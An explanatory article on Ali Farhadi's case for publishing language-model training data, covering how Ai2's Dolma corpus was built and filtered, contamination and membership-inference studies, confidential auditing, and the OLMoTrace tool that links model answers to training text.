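# Ali Farhadi on releasing training data: the Dolma corpus and data transparency

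## Farhadi's case for making training data public

Ali Farhadi is a computer scientist who led the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) from July 2023 to March 2026. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, in 2014. Farhadi has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2012 and, according to his Ai2 biography, first joined the institute in 2015 to lead its computer vision research. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, a startup that ran AI models on small devices. Apple bought it, and he led machine learning work at Apple until he returned to Ai2 as chief executive. In the newsletter that announced his appointment, Ai2's *Our new CEO, a Best Paper Award at CVPR* (2023), he called for AI research in which "data, algorithms, and models are open and available to all."

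Many companies let people download their models, but very few publish the text those models were trained on. Farhadi argues that without this text, outsiders can use a model but cannot study it properly.

### How a model learns, and what a developer can release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, split into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and it repeats this trillions of times. In an October 2023 keynote, which the venture capital firm Madrona published as *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi* (2023), Farhadi said that researchers still could not explain why such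 a simple exercise produces so many abilities.

Developers now often add a mid-training stage that uses a smaller set of higher-quality text. Post-training comes last and teaches the model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. The finished weights contain no readable copy of the corpus, but a model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, which researchers call memorization.

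A developer who releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. OpenAI did this in 2025. According to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, the company gave details of the models' architecture but described the training data only as having a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge." A fully open release also includes the training data, training code, evaluations, documentation and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Ai2's Olmo models are fully open, and Ai2 trained the first of them on a three-trillion-token corpus called Dolma. Researchers can query any open-weight model and inspect its internal numbers. If the model is fully open, they can also search its training data and, with enough computing power, change that data and retrain the model to see the effect.

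### The argument

In late 2023, Farhadi made his fullest case for public training data in a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and people from industry, research and civil society. He started with definitions because he thought the debate over "open" and "closed" models had become murky. He wrote that openness is a spectrum, but that Ai2 calls a model "open" only when the developer releases it in full: training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. By that standard, most models that companies advertise as open are not. He had criticized them more harshly in the keynote, where he described developers who train on unknown data, then "toss it over the fence and slap a license to it."

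He then turned to transparency, which he said has two parts. The developer must fully and publicly disclose the training components and process, and it must be possible to evaluate the model comprehensively and scientifically. He presented these as separate, but the evaluation depends on the disclosure. Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics test. If the test questions were in its training corpus, a problem known as contamination, the score may reflect recall more than skill, and nobody can tell without checking the corpus. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) reported that Ai2 made this point when it launched its first OLMo model. Farhadi repeated it a few months later in an interview for Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024): "Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation."

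Farhadi then turned to explainability, the study of why a model behaves as it does or gives a particular output. He told the senators that researchers "cannot make progress on this research with closed models," and asked them not to regulate explainability yet, since nobody knew why AI systems make certain decisions. Around the same time, he told *The New York Times* that he wanted a "glass box" that people could open up and then "explain partly what's happening inside," a remark Ai2 (2023) reprinted in its newsletter. The word "partly" makes this claim more modest than his Senate statement, and probably more accurate.

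Farhadi disagreed with people who favour closed models because they think them inherently safer. "Closed and safe are not synonyms," he wrote. He also made the stronger claim that closing models off from public and expert scrutiny does not lead to safety. His reasoning is clearer in the June 2024 interview with Axios, where he said that if a threat does appear, he would rather have "millions of experts" able to work on it than a handful of company employees.

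Farhadi also makes an economic argument. In the keynote he complained that when one laboratory builds a good model in secret, others run hundreds of expensive experiments to work out how, using energy and water in the process. By February 2025 he was also citing national competitiveness. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheap model, built partly with a post-training method that Ai2 had helped develop, and Farhadi told GeekWire that promoting open approaches was the only way for the United States to keep its edge.

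Of these reasons, only the scientific argument really depends on publishing the data. DeepSeek released weights and described its methods but did not publish its training corpus, so its success is evidence for sharing models and techniques. The argument that millions of experts could find and patch flaws also applies to releasing weights, since many of them could do this with the weights alone.

### Which questions need the data

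Many questions about a model can be answered without its training data. Anyone who can query a model can measure how often it gives wrong medical advice, whether it treats patients differently by race, or whether it will help with a cyberattack. With the weights, interpretability researchers can also trace which internal components contribute to an answer, and they regularly do this on open-weight models whose corpora they have never seen. So Farhadi's statement that explainability cannot advance on closed models is too strong if "closed" covers everything short of a full release. It is more defensible for explanations that trace a model's behavior to its training text, such as whether it learned a false belief from one much-copied web page.

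Researchers have spent years developing methods, called membership inference, to determine whether a given text was in a model's training corpus without seeing the corpus. Most of these methods rely on the fact that a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on Ai2's OLMo 2 models. They took nine kinds of training text and paired each with outside text of similar vocabulary and, where they could, similar quality and date. They excluded any outside text if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the corpus. As a check, they tried to separate the two groups by word counts alone, without using the model, and did no better than chance.

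The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, meaning that, given one text from the corpus and one from outside it, they ranked the pair correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even that average slightly overstates their performance. The best method that needs no labelled examples compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. It scored 0.78 on mid-training text, largely because curated mathematics problems are easy to spot, but only 0.59 on pretraining text. When Shi and colleagues matched the two groups less carefully, scores changed by as much as 0.42, which suggests that some impressive earlier results came from differences between the texts and had little to do with what the model had memorized.

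This is good evidence for Farhadi's case, but it has two limits. The methods worked mainly from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so a technique that reads the weights directly might do better. They also judged one text at a time. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, another 2026 study of OLMo 2, distinguishes that from asking whether a whole collection was in the training data. A newspaper with 100,000 articles can combine many weak signals. The work also supports Farhadi in another way, because Shi and colleagues needed the corpus to measure how badly outsiders do without it. They chose OLMo 2 because, among the open models they considered, only it and OLMo 3 gave complete access to the data from every stage of training.

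In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), Ai2 lists studies for which it says a fully open model was essential. In one, Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. It is hard to see how they could have done this without the data, since they had to find the paraphrases first. Ai2's claim is more debatable for the study on demographic bias in clinical applications, because researchers can detect that kind of bias from the model's answers, although they need the corpus to find out where it came from.

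### Would confidential access do?

Someone can need access to training data without needing the developer to publish it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) break data access into levels. At the lowest, a developer answers yes or no when someone asks whether a particular document is in the corpus. Higher levels give access to a sample or subset, and then to everything. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her novel needs only the lowest level, as long as she can trust the answer. Trusting it is difficult because, as Shen and colleagues point out, it is very hard to verify that a developer has disclosed all of its training data when nobody knows what might be missing. Full publication does not remove that doubt entirely, although a sceptic with enough money could use the code and the corpus to retrain the model and compare the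 two. Finding out whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned, requires contracts and records rather than the corpus.

Auditors bound by confidentiality could see far more than a yes-or-no answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers relevant training data as well as source code, logs and internal documents. For a fixed question, such as whether a corpus contains a particular set of test items, an honest auditor with that access would be about as useful as publication and would keep the company's secrets. As of January 2026, however, developers still decided what access outsiders got, and often let them only query the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise describes companies' internal teams as having the deepest technical access.

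Farhadi's standard requires public disclosure because even a well-run confidential audit would not let other researchers repeat the auditor's search or ask questions the auditor never thought of. Confidential access can hold a company to account, but it is a poor substitute if the aim is a science of language models in which researchers build on each other's work.

### The case for keeping data closed

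The safety objection to openness is mostly about weights. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department, recommends preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had championed open-weight models, signalled in 2025 that it might hold back future ones, citing potential safety concerns. The worry is serious because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Farhadi's millions of experts would have to fix problems faster than others exploit them, and he offered no evidence that they would.

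The objection does not automatically apply to training data. Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, urged the same department to consider marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open model adds beyond that from closed models or existing tools like search engines. Most of a pretraining corpus is text from the public web, so publishing it should add little risk. A carefully chosen collection of virology protocols, for example, would add more. A developer could also publish the data and withhold the weights. This would meet the Center for AI Policy's recommendation as written, but it would help a well-funded rival or a hostile state train its own model.

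Companies withhold training data more because of competition than because they fear legal exposure. When the Associated Press asked Farhadi in February 2025 why more developers do not share their data, he guessed that some of it contains "questionable material", which points to the legal concern. But he also called the data the real intellectual property, "probably the most sacred part" of a model. Companies spend heavily on collecting and refining it, and he thought they were right to see value in it.

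That concession leaves a gap in his case. Duplicated experiments are a waste for the field, but the company that ran them first gains an advantage when its rivals spend money repeating them. Farhadi partly acknowledges this in his Senate statement, where he asks for public investment in computing power, data and evaluation, and for incentives such as reasonable protections for developers who open their models. Those are reasons for governments and nonprofits to fund open data, but they give a company with a valuable corpus little reason to release it.

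### Departure from Ai2

Ai2 announced on March 12, 2026, that Farhadi was stepping down. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale of AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

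Later that month Farhadi joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own advanced models. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project, went too. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo, who had led the work on Dolma.

Ai2's own funding was also changing. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that its main backer, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing overall annual funding with a proposal-based process. They expected the fund to favour applied uses of AI over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that it was still developing its own strategies. Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes, and it kept a separate five-year, $152 million project, backed by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to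 build fully open models for science. Ai2 says it remains committed to full openness.

None of this shows whether Farhadi changed his mind about data. Hilf's explanation is about what a nonprofit can afford, and a person can believe in open corpora while working somewhere that does not publish them. In an August 2026 interview with GeekWire, when he was running the Superintelligence team, Farhadi called himself "a big advocate of open source" and said that there were now more credible Western open-source models than in his Ai2 days. He did not rule out an open release from Microsoft, though nothing seemed to be planned for the near term. He talked about keeping business customers' proprietary data private, which is a separate issue from publishing a pretraining corpus. No public statement he has made about publishing one since the move has come to light.

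## How Dolma was built and what outsiders can check in it

Ai2 released the first version of Dolma in August 2023, a few weeks after Farhadi became chief executive. The team under Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo had downloaded the raw text between March and June, before he started. When he argued for open data in the Senate that autumn, he was defending something his staff had already done. The team thanked him for feedback in their paper on the corpus but did not list him as an author.

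*Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), the datasheet for the first release, lists 3.08 trillion tokens in 5.2 billion documents. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), the full paper, describes version 1.6. The team started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and kept 11 terabytes, which hold 3.06 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Between the two versions, the team added Reddit posts and a step that removes identical documents. That step probably explains why the document count fell.

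| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | computer code | 210 | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | social media posts | 377 | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | research papers | 38.8 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedia articles and textbooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.1% |

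Common Crawl is a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages dating back to 2007. The team used 25 of its snapshots, from 2020 to 2023, and added C4, an older set of cleaned web pages. They wanted Dolma to resemble the data behind other companies' models, so they followed what was known about that data where they could. Meta had disclosed that it trained its first LLaMA model on a mix of 67% Common Crawl and 15% C4, for a total of 82% web text, which is very close to Dolma's share. But the team left out Books3, a collection of books that Meta used for LLaMA and that is at the centre of copyright lawsuits.

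### From raw pages to training text

Most of the cleaning was done on the web pages. It began with CCNet, software that the makers of several earlier corpora also used. A small classifier estimated how likely each page was to be in English, and the pipeline dropped any page that scored below 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. CCNet also deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus. These made up about 70% of all paragraphs. Together these steps reduced the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

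Next, the pipeline removes repeated pages. Crawlers often visit the same address more than once, so the pipeline keeps one copy per URL, which removed 53.2% of documents. It then removes documents with identical text, such as a news story that several newspapers carry. This step cut 14.9% of the remainder. Both steps take little compute, and they leave about 398 of every 1,000 pages for the slower filters.

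The quality rules come next and check only whether a page looks like prose, not whether it is true or well written. Most come from Gopher, a DeepMind language model. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". It fails if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point or more than 30% are duplicates.

Another rule, from C4, deals with text that does not end in punctuation. Soldaini and colleagues write in the body of the paper that it removes individual paragraphs, but in the datasheet at the back they write that it removes a whole document when more than half of its lines lack end punctuation. These two rules would produce different corpora. To find out which one the team used, a reader can look at the code, which Ai2 also published.

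To find toxic text, the team trained two classifiers, one for hateful sentences and one for obscene ones, on forum comments already labeled with terms such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". Each classifier scores sentences from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes those that score above 0.4.

The filter for personal information is much cruder. It matches patterns of characters to find only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, because software that recognizes other personal details was too slow for so much text. The pipeline replaces each match with a placeholder if a page has five or fewer, and discards the page if it has more, since a page with that many matches probably contains other private details too. Someone's name, home address or medical history will usually get through.

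It is also unclear how much this filter removed. In the body of the paper, the team report masking details in 0.02% of documents and discarding 0.001%. The datasheet lists 0.05% and 0.11%, so the figures for discarded documents differ by a factor of about a hundred. The datasheet's numbers match those Ai2 published for version 1.0 and may be out of date.

Last, the pipeline removes repeated paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by the same author. This step removed 18.7% of paragraphs. Comparing every pair of paragraphs would take far too long, so the team used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. A few mathematical functions turn each paragraph into a handful of positions in the row, say 12, 507 and 9,041, and the program sets those bits to one. If a paragraph's bits are all one already, the program treats it as a repeat. An exact copy always produces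 the same positions, so the filter never misses one. Occasionally, though, unrelated paragraphs have already set all of a new paragraph's bits, and the program removes it by mistake.

### How small test models guided the choices

When earlier developers had kept quiet about a step or disagreed about it, as they often had, the team ran an experiment. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters (weights) on text that had gone through a particular filter and an identical model on text that had not, then compared the two on eight tests of reading, science and common sense. Farhadi had co-written one of the tests, HellaSwag, in 2019. Each run stopped at 150 billion tokens, about 5% of Dolma, because training every test model to completion would have cost too much.

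In the team's tests, C4's punctuation rule alone produced better models than either the full set of C4 rules or all of the Gopher rules. Combining that rule with the Gopher rules worked best. For Reddit, the team compared three formats: every post and comment as its own document, comments joined into partial conversations, and whole threads. Models trained on the separate documents did best.

At the 0.4 threshold, the toxicity filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text. The team also tried 0.0004, which removes almost any text with a hint of toxicity. That threshold removed between 29.1% and 34.9%, and models trained on the remaining text generally scored higher. The team still chose 0.4, because the stricter threshold would have left them short of the two to three trillion tokens they wanted. They had not foreseen how little the various filters would overlap, so the filters together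 removed more text than expected.

Dolma 1.6 therefore contains toxic text that its makers had reason to think would make models worse. They disclosed this and planned to start the next version with more web pages and filter more strictly. Because the text is public, users who would accept a smaller corpus to reduce toxicity can filter it again themselves without waiting for that version.

As a final check, the team trained a model called OLMo-1B on about 3.1 trillion tokens. It averaged 60.3% on the eight tests, against 59.4% for TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on about as much text. StableLM 2, also of similar size, scored 66.5%. Its developer had not disclosed what was in its training data, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from better text.

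A bigger worry is that choices suited to a small model may not suit a large one. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their decisions may not be relevant to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a range that includes many models.

### Looking for test questions

Researchers can also use a Bloom filter to check a public corpus for contamination. They load the filter with the test items, then run the corpus through it and flag every paragraph that matches.

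The Dolma team checked the corpus for overlap with Paloma, a collection of texts that researchers use to measure how well a model predicts many kinds of writing. They flagged any paragraph of more than 13 tokens that also occurred in Paloma. Before training OLMo-1B, they removed every document with a flagged paragraph, which was at most 0.02% of documents.

Dolma contained far more of the question-and-answer tests. Six datasets appeared in full, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Dolma also contained over 90% of the test items from each of four others, including HumanEval, a popular programming test. Many of the copies were in the code from GitHub, where people often store test datasets alongside their own software.

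The team left the contaminated datasets out of their main suite, but they cited HumanEval to support their code filters because models trained with those filters predicted its text better. Most of HumanEval is in the corpus, so some of that improvement could come from memorized copies. Outsiders can spot this small flaw only because the team published both the contamination figures and the experiment.

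Because the Bloom filter checks for exact matches, it will almost certainly miss a test question with one word changed. A low contamination figure therefore cannot rule out the paraphrased test questions that Arb Research and its university partners studied in Olmo 3.

### Measuring what is in the corpus

The team found the copied tests with *What's In My Big Data?*, a set of tools for searching and counting the contents of very large corpora. Yanai Elazar, then a young investigator at Ai2, developed the tools with collaborators at Ai2 and several universities. Ai2 announced them in a late 2023 newsletter, which included a complaint that researchers "lack the technical tools to process" such data "and the language to discuss it."

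Running the tools on Dolma revealed details that a list of its sources would not. Google Patents contributes more tokens than any other website, followed by the scientific publishers Nature and Frontiers. Most documents date from 2020 to 2022, and 63.6% of the web documents come from ".com" addresses. The language filter worked well but not perfectly. The tools could not identify the language of 0.86% of documents and classed another 0.06% as Chinese.

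The team also checked whether their filters were biased against some varieties of English. They ran the language filter on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from nine countries, and the filter classified every document as English. They tested the toxicity filter on comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries. The share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two places, which the team took to suggest "little to no bias."

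That second conclusion is too reassuring. If the filter marks 3% of comments from one country and 6% from another, the gap is only three percentage points, but the second country loses twice the share of its comments. Comparing countries also cannot reveal bias against a dialect within one country, such as African American English. Soldaini and colleagues themselves cite research showing that toxicity detectors are biased against minority groups. Anyone can run a better test, since the filter's training data and the Reddit comments are both available.

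### Connecting the data to a model's behavior

Counting words in a corpus can reveal a skew, but showing that the skew affects a model takes more work. The cleanest way is to change the data and train again. The Dolma team did this with computer code, training three models on web text with 0%, 5% or 15% code mixed in and testing them on simple reasoning puzzles called bAbI. The model trained without code solved none of the puzzles, while the models trained with 5% and 15% code solved 8.8% and 10.1%. All three failed completely on school mathematics problems, even with extra training. When the team trained them to answer by writing short Python programs, they scored 11.8%, 14.2% and 14.7%, in order of increasing code.

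So a small amount of code made most of the difference. The team saw a similar effect with research papers. A model trained on a mix with 4.9% reference texts, mainly papers, predicted academic writing almost as well as one trained on a mix with 24.2%. This matters for bias because a model may need only a modest share of text about a group or subject to handle it well, but leaving that text out altogether can make the model much worse at it.

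Outside researchers have used the later Olmo models to trace a model's behavior back to its training text, which nobody could do with the weights alone. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the doctoral student Glenn Matlin and a co-author did this for a model's social reasoning. They found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence on that reasoning. This skew is towards a kind of writing, but the same approach could apply to a skew towards a demographic group.

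Ai2's July 2026 post on open research gives further examples, but no numbers for them. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical applications. They also examined whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff, the date its knowledge is supposed to end, matches the information it relies on. An outsider can test part of this by asking the model about dated events, but needs the corpus to find out why the answers don't match the stated cutoff. Another group, from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center, investigated how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names. Their work depended on the data because they used infini-gram, Ai2's search engine for very large bodies of text. Ai2 later said that research on drug names had exposed gaps in a model's medical knowledge.

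### Can someone else repeat the training?

If Ai2 had left something important out of its published data, a model trained on that data should turn out differently from Ai2's own. Engineers at Google tested this in September 2026, although their main aim was to try out their own training software. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that they retrained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch on Google's chips, through both pretraining and mid-training, and that their model matched Ai2's on text that neither had trained on. This is much stronger evidence of complete disclosure than a developer's word, but a close match could not rule out a small omission. The audit was also not fully independent, because Ai2's team are among the listed authors.

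Rebuilding the corpus itself is harder because of the Reddit posts. They came from an archive called Pushshift, which stopped distributing them after Reddit changed its terms, so anyone who wants the originals now has to rely on unofficial copies. Each web document carries its URL, so a researcher can go back to the original page in Common Crawl. The software is also fast enough, since the team estimated that one large cloud machine could filter all 200 terabytes in about five days.

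### What publication cannot fix

The team chose English for Dolma because the best-known recipes were for English, and they admit that this reinforces the habit of treating English as the default. Researchers can learn little from Dolma about how a model learns Swahili, or why it is worse at Swahili than at English.

No one can read the whole corpus. It has about 2.3 trillion words, so a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 17,000 years. Search tools help when a researcher knows what to look for, but they are much less useful for finding a problem nobody has thought of.

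Dolma may not resemble the data behind the most widely used models, and this is its hardest limitation to get around. The team surveyed what other developers had disclosed and found that OpenAI had given few details about GPT-4's data, and that they knew "next to nothing" about the data for Anthropic's Claude. Many developers also train on material that Ai2 could not obtain or redistribute. Findings from Dolma about how models learn in general may well apply to those systems, but finding a particular test or a particular person's phone number in Dolma does not show that it is in their training data too.

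### Dolma's successors

Ai2 has kept publishing its data as the models have grown. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the model's 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion version on up to 6 trillion, all from open data. These figures count all tokens used in training, including any repeats, so they can be larger than the corpus.

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with Dolma 3, a corpus of 9.3 trillion tokens. A tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, describes its three parts: a general mix for pretraining, a smaller set of high-quality text for mid-training, and a set that trains the model to handle long documents. Much of the new material is scientific. *Dolma 3*, a summary of Ai2's technical report, reports that 156 million of 238 million PDFs remained after text was extracted and duplicates were removed.

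The first Dolma team used fixed rules to judge the quality of web pages and avoided using models for this. For Dolma 3, Ai2 also classified documents by topic and quality, then repeated the better ones in the training mix. This gives the classifier a great deal of influence over what a model learns, so outsiders have more reason to inspect it.

Later releases vary slightly in how open they are. In March 2026, Ai2 released the weights, checkpoints and training code for Olmo Hybrid, a model with a more efficient design (Ai2, 2026). Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* model card names Dolma 3 as the pretraining data for the Olmo series but lists the training logs as "coming soon."

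On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) says the institute is opening the training data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size, and two later stages added 100 billion each. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for the PyTorch software, points out that Ai2 reports results from post-training experiments but has not released the post-trained models or the code for that stage.

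Olmicro also bears on the worry that results from small test models may not hold for large ones. Ai2 could predict the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points from the scores of the four smaller ones. That is encouraging, but all five models used the same recipe, so the result does not show that the better of two filters for a small model will also be better for one with 70 billion parameters. The practical benefit may be the low price. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, so a university laboratory could afford to remove a source from the data, train again and measure the difference.

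## How OLMoTrace links a model's answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool Ai2 released in April 2025, links a model's answer to its training data in a few seconds, though it gives weaker evidence than retraining the model would. A user asks an Olmo model a question in the Ai2 Playground, a public website, and clicks a button below the answer. The site then highlights phrases that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them.

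*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which covers every stage of training and contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Farhadi co-authored the paper in an advisory role.

OLMoTrace searches the training text after the model has finished its answer, so it doesn't affect what the model writes. Services such as Perplexity instead find documents first and have the model write from them.

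Ai2 launched OLMoTrace with the 32- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and a smaller model called OLMoE. It later added Olmo 3, and the newest model known to work with the tool is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think. The code is public. Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher, told VentureBeat that a company that keeps its training data secret could still run the same search internally.

### From an answer to a list of documents

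The program first splits the answer into tokens and finds the longest runs of tokens that also occur in the training data. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it cannot start or stop in the middle of a word. If one run lies inside another, the program drops the shorter one.

Most of these matches are dull, so the program keeps only the rarest, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, rounded up. For a 458-token answer, it keeps 23. The program scores a phrase by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and a lower score means a rarer phrase. Three tokens that each have a frequency of 0.00001 score 10⁻¹⁵, while five tokens that each have a frequency of 0.01 score 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter phrase ranks as rarer. The team originally kept the longest phrases, and when they switched to this score, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant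 rose from 57.1% to 64.3%. However, the score doesn't account for how often the words occur together, so a stock phrase made of fairly uncommon words can still rank as rare.

Next, the program fetches up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping phrases and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents sharing distinctive words with the user's question and the model's answer. It highlights phrases from higher-ranked documents more brightly.

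### Why one lookup is enough

A 458-token answer contains 105,111 runs of tokens, and checking each one against trillions of tokens would take far too long. OLMoTrace avoids this with infini-gram, the search engine that the drug-name researchers also used. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every ending of a text.

Suppose the whole training corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". It has six endings, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order they are:

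1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

The computer doesn't need to store all this text, only the position where each ending starts.

Suppose a model writes "the cat slept on the mat". The program looks up the whole answer and finds that it would belong between entries 5 and 6. The answer shares its first two words with entry 5 and only its first word with entry 6, so the longest match from the first word is "the cat". No other entry can match more words, because alphabetical order puts entries that share the most opening words next to each other. The program therefore needs only one lookup per starting point to find the longest match, however long it is.

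OLMoTrace repeats this search from each word of the answer. From "cat" it finds only "cat", which is already part of "the cat". From "slept" it finds nothing, and from "on" it finds "on the mat". It then drops the shorter matches contained in longer ones, leaving "the cat" and "on the mat".

For the real corpus, each lookup halves the list about 40 times to find the right place. Each step needs two disk reads, and Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts, so the program makes about 960 reads per token. At 80,000 reads a second, a 458-token answer should take about 5.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 4.46 seconds over 98 conversations, including the time to fetch the documents.

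The team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, counting a 2 or 3 as relevant. In the final version, 63.3% of the top-ranked documents were relevant, as were 55.1% of the top five. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.73 with a human expert's, but the expert had rated an earlier version of the tool. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to choose the final settings, apparently on the same conversations, so the final figures may be slightly too high.

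"Relevant" here means only that a passage is on the right topic. If someone asks about breast cancer symptoms, a passage about a side effect of breast cancer treatment scores 2, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

### What people found

According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 incorrectly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. Ai2 used OLMoTrace to trace the error to post-training data and made changes for the 32-billion-parameter version. Liu also told VentureBeat that the team had learned through the tool that some of OLMo 2's post-training data "was not good."

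This explanation is convincing because text that gives a date is almost the only basis for a model's answer about its own cutoff. However, the comparison was not a controlled test, because the corrected model was also larger.

A cutoff date can mislead people even when the model reports it correctly. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins study that measured how well Olmo and other models predicted dated versions of the same documents. Many models best predicted versions from well before their stated cutoff. Recent web crawls still contain old pages, and deduplication can affect which version of a page survives. The researchers could not verify their findings for the closed models they tested.

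Ai2's best-known example involves the sum 36+59. Anthropic had studied how its Claude model works it out and traced the answer to a calculation inside the model. Ai2 researchers then found the sum, with its answer of 95, several times in their own training data. GeekWire reported that it was possible, "or maybe even probable", that the model had simply repeated an answer it had seen.

"Probable" is too strong. Ai2 searched Olmo's training data, while Anthropic looked inside Claude, whose training data is not public. Claude's data may well contain the sum too, but the two findings are compatible because a model can calculate an answer that it has also seen.

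A better test would use one model for both. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains most of them. Researchers could choose much longer numbers, confirm that the sums are not in the corpus, and check whether the model still gets them right, which it could not do by reciting them.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMo solved a problem correctly, and one line of its working also appears in its post-training data. The line is a calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. Since this is a standard formula with the numbers filled in, the match does not show how the model came to use the formula.

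Some users found the results less helpful. In *Meet OLMoTrace*, a writer for The AI Economy asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, and one match led to a document about the Soviet Union. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked Olmo 3-Think for a short biography of himself. The biography included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace did not help him find out why, because it matched phrases such as "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" to documents that had nothing to do with him.

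### A match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as having "a causal effect on the LM output", or as citations or supporting evidence for it. Thousands of pages may contain the same phrase, and the model may not depend on any one of them. A match also doesn't show that a statement is true, because the training data can contain the same false statement as the answer.

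The tool also misses paraphrases. If the training data contains "the Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair" and the model writes "Seattle built its famous tower for a fair in 1962", the tool finds no useful match, although the information is the same. A true statement may therefore have no match, so HKUST Library is wrong to suggest that a lack of matches points to a possible hallucination, meaning something the model made up. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* similarly reported that users could tell whether an answer came from memorized knowledge or "pure hallucination", but they can't do so reliably, because a false statement may also have several matches.

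Farhadi described the tool more boldly than his colleagues. He told reporters that it turned "a black box to a glass box". He told The AI Economy that it "connects the output to the input, as simple as that," and suggested people could use the links to score answers for hallucination, assuming the training text was factual. In the same article, Liu said the tool showed only "some associations", some of which might deserve a closer look. Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

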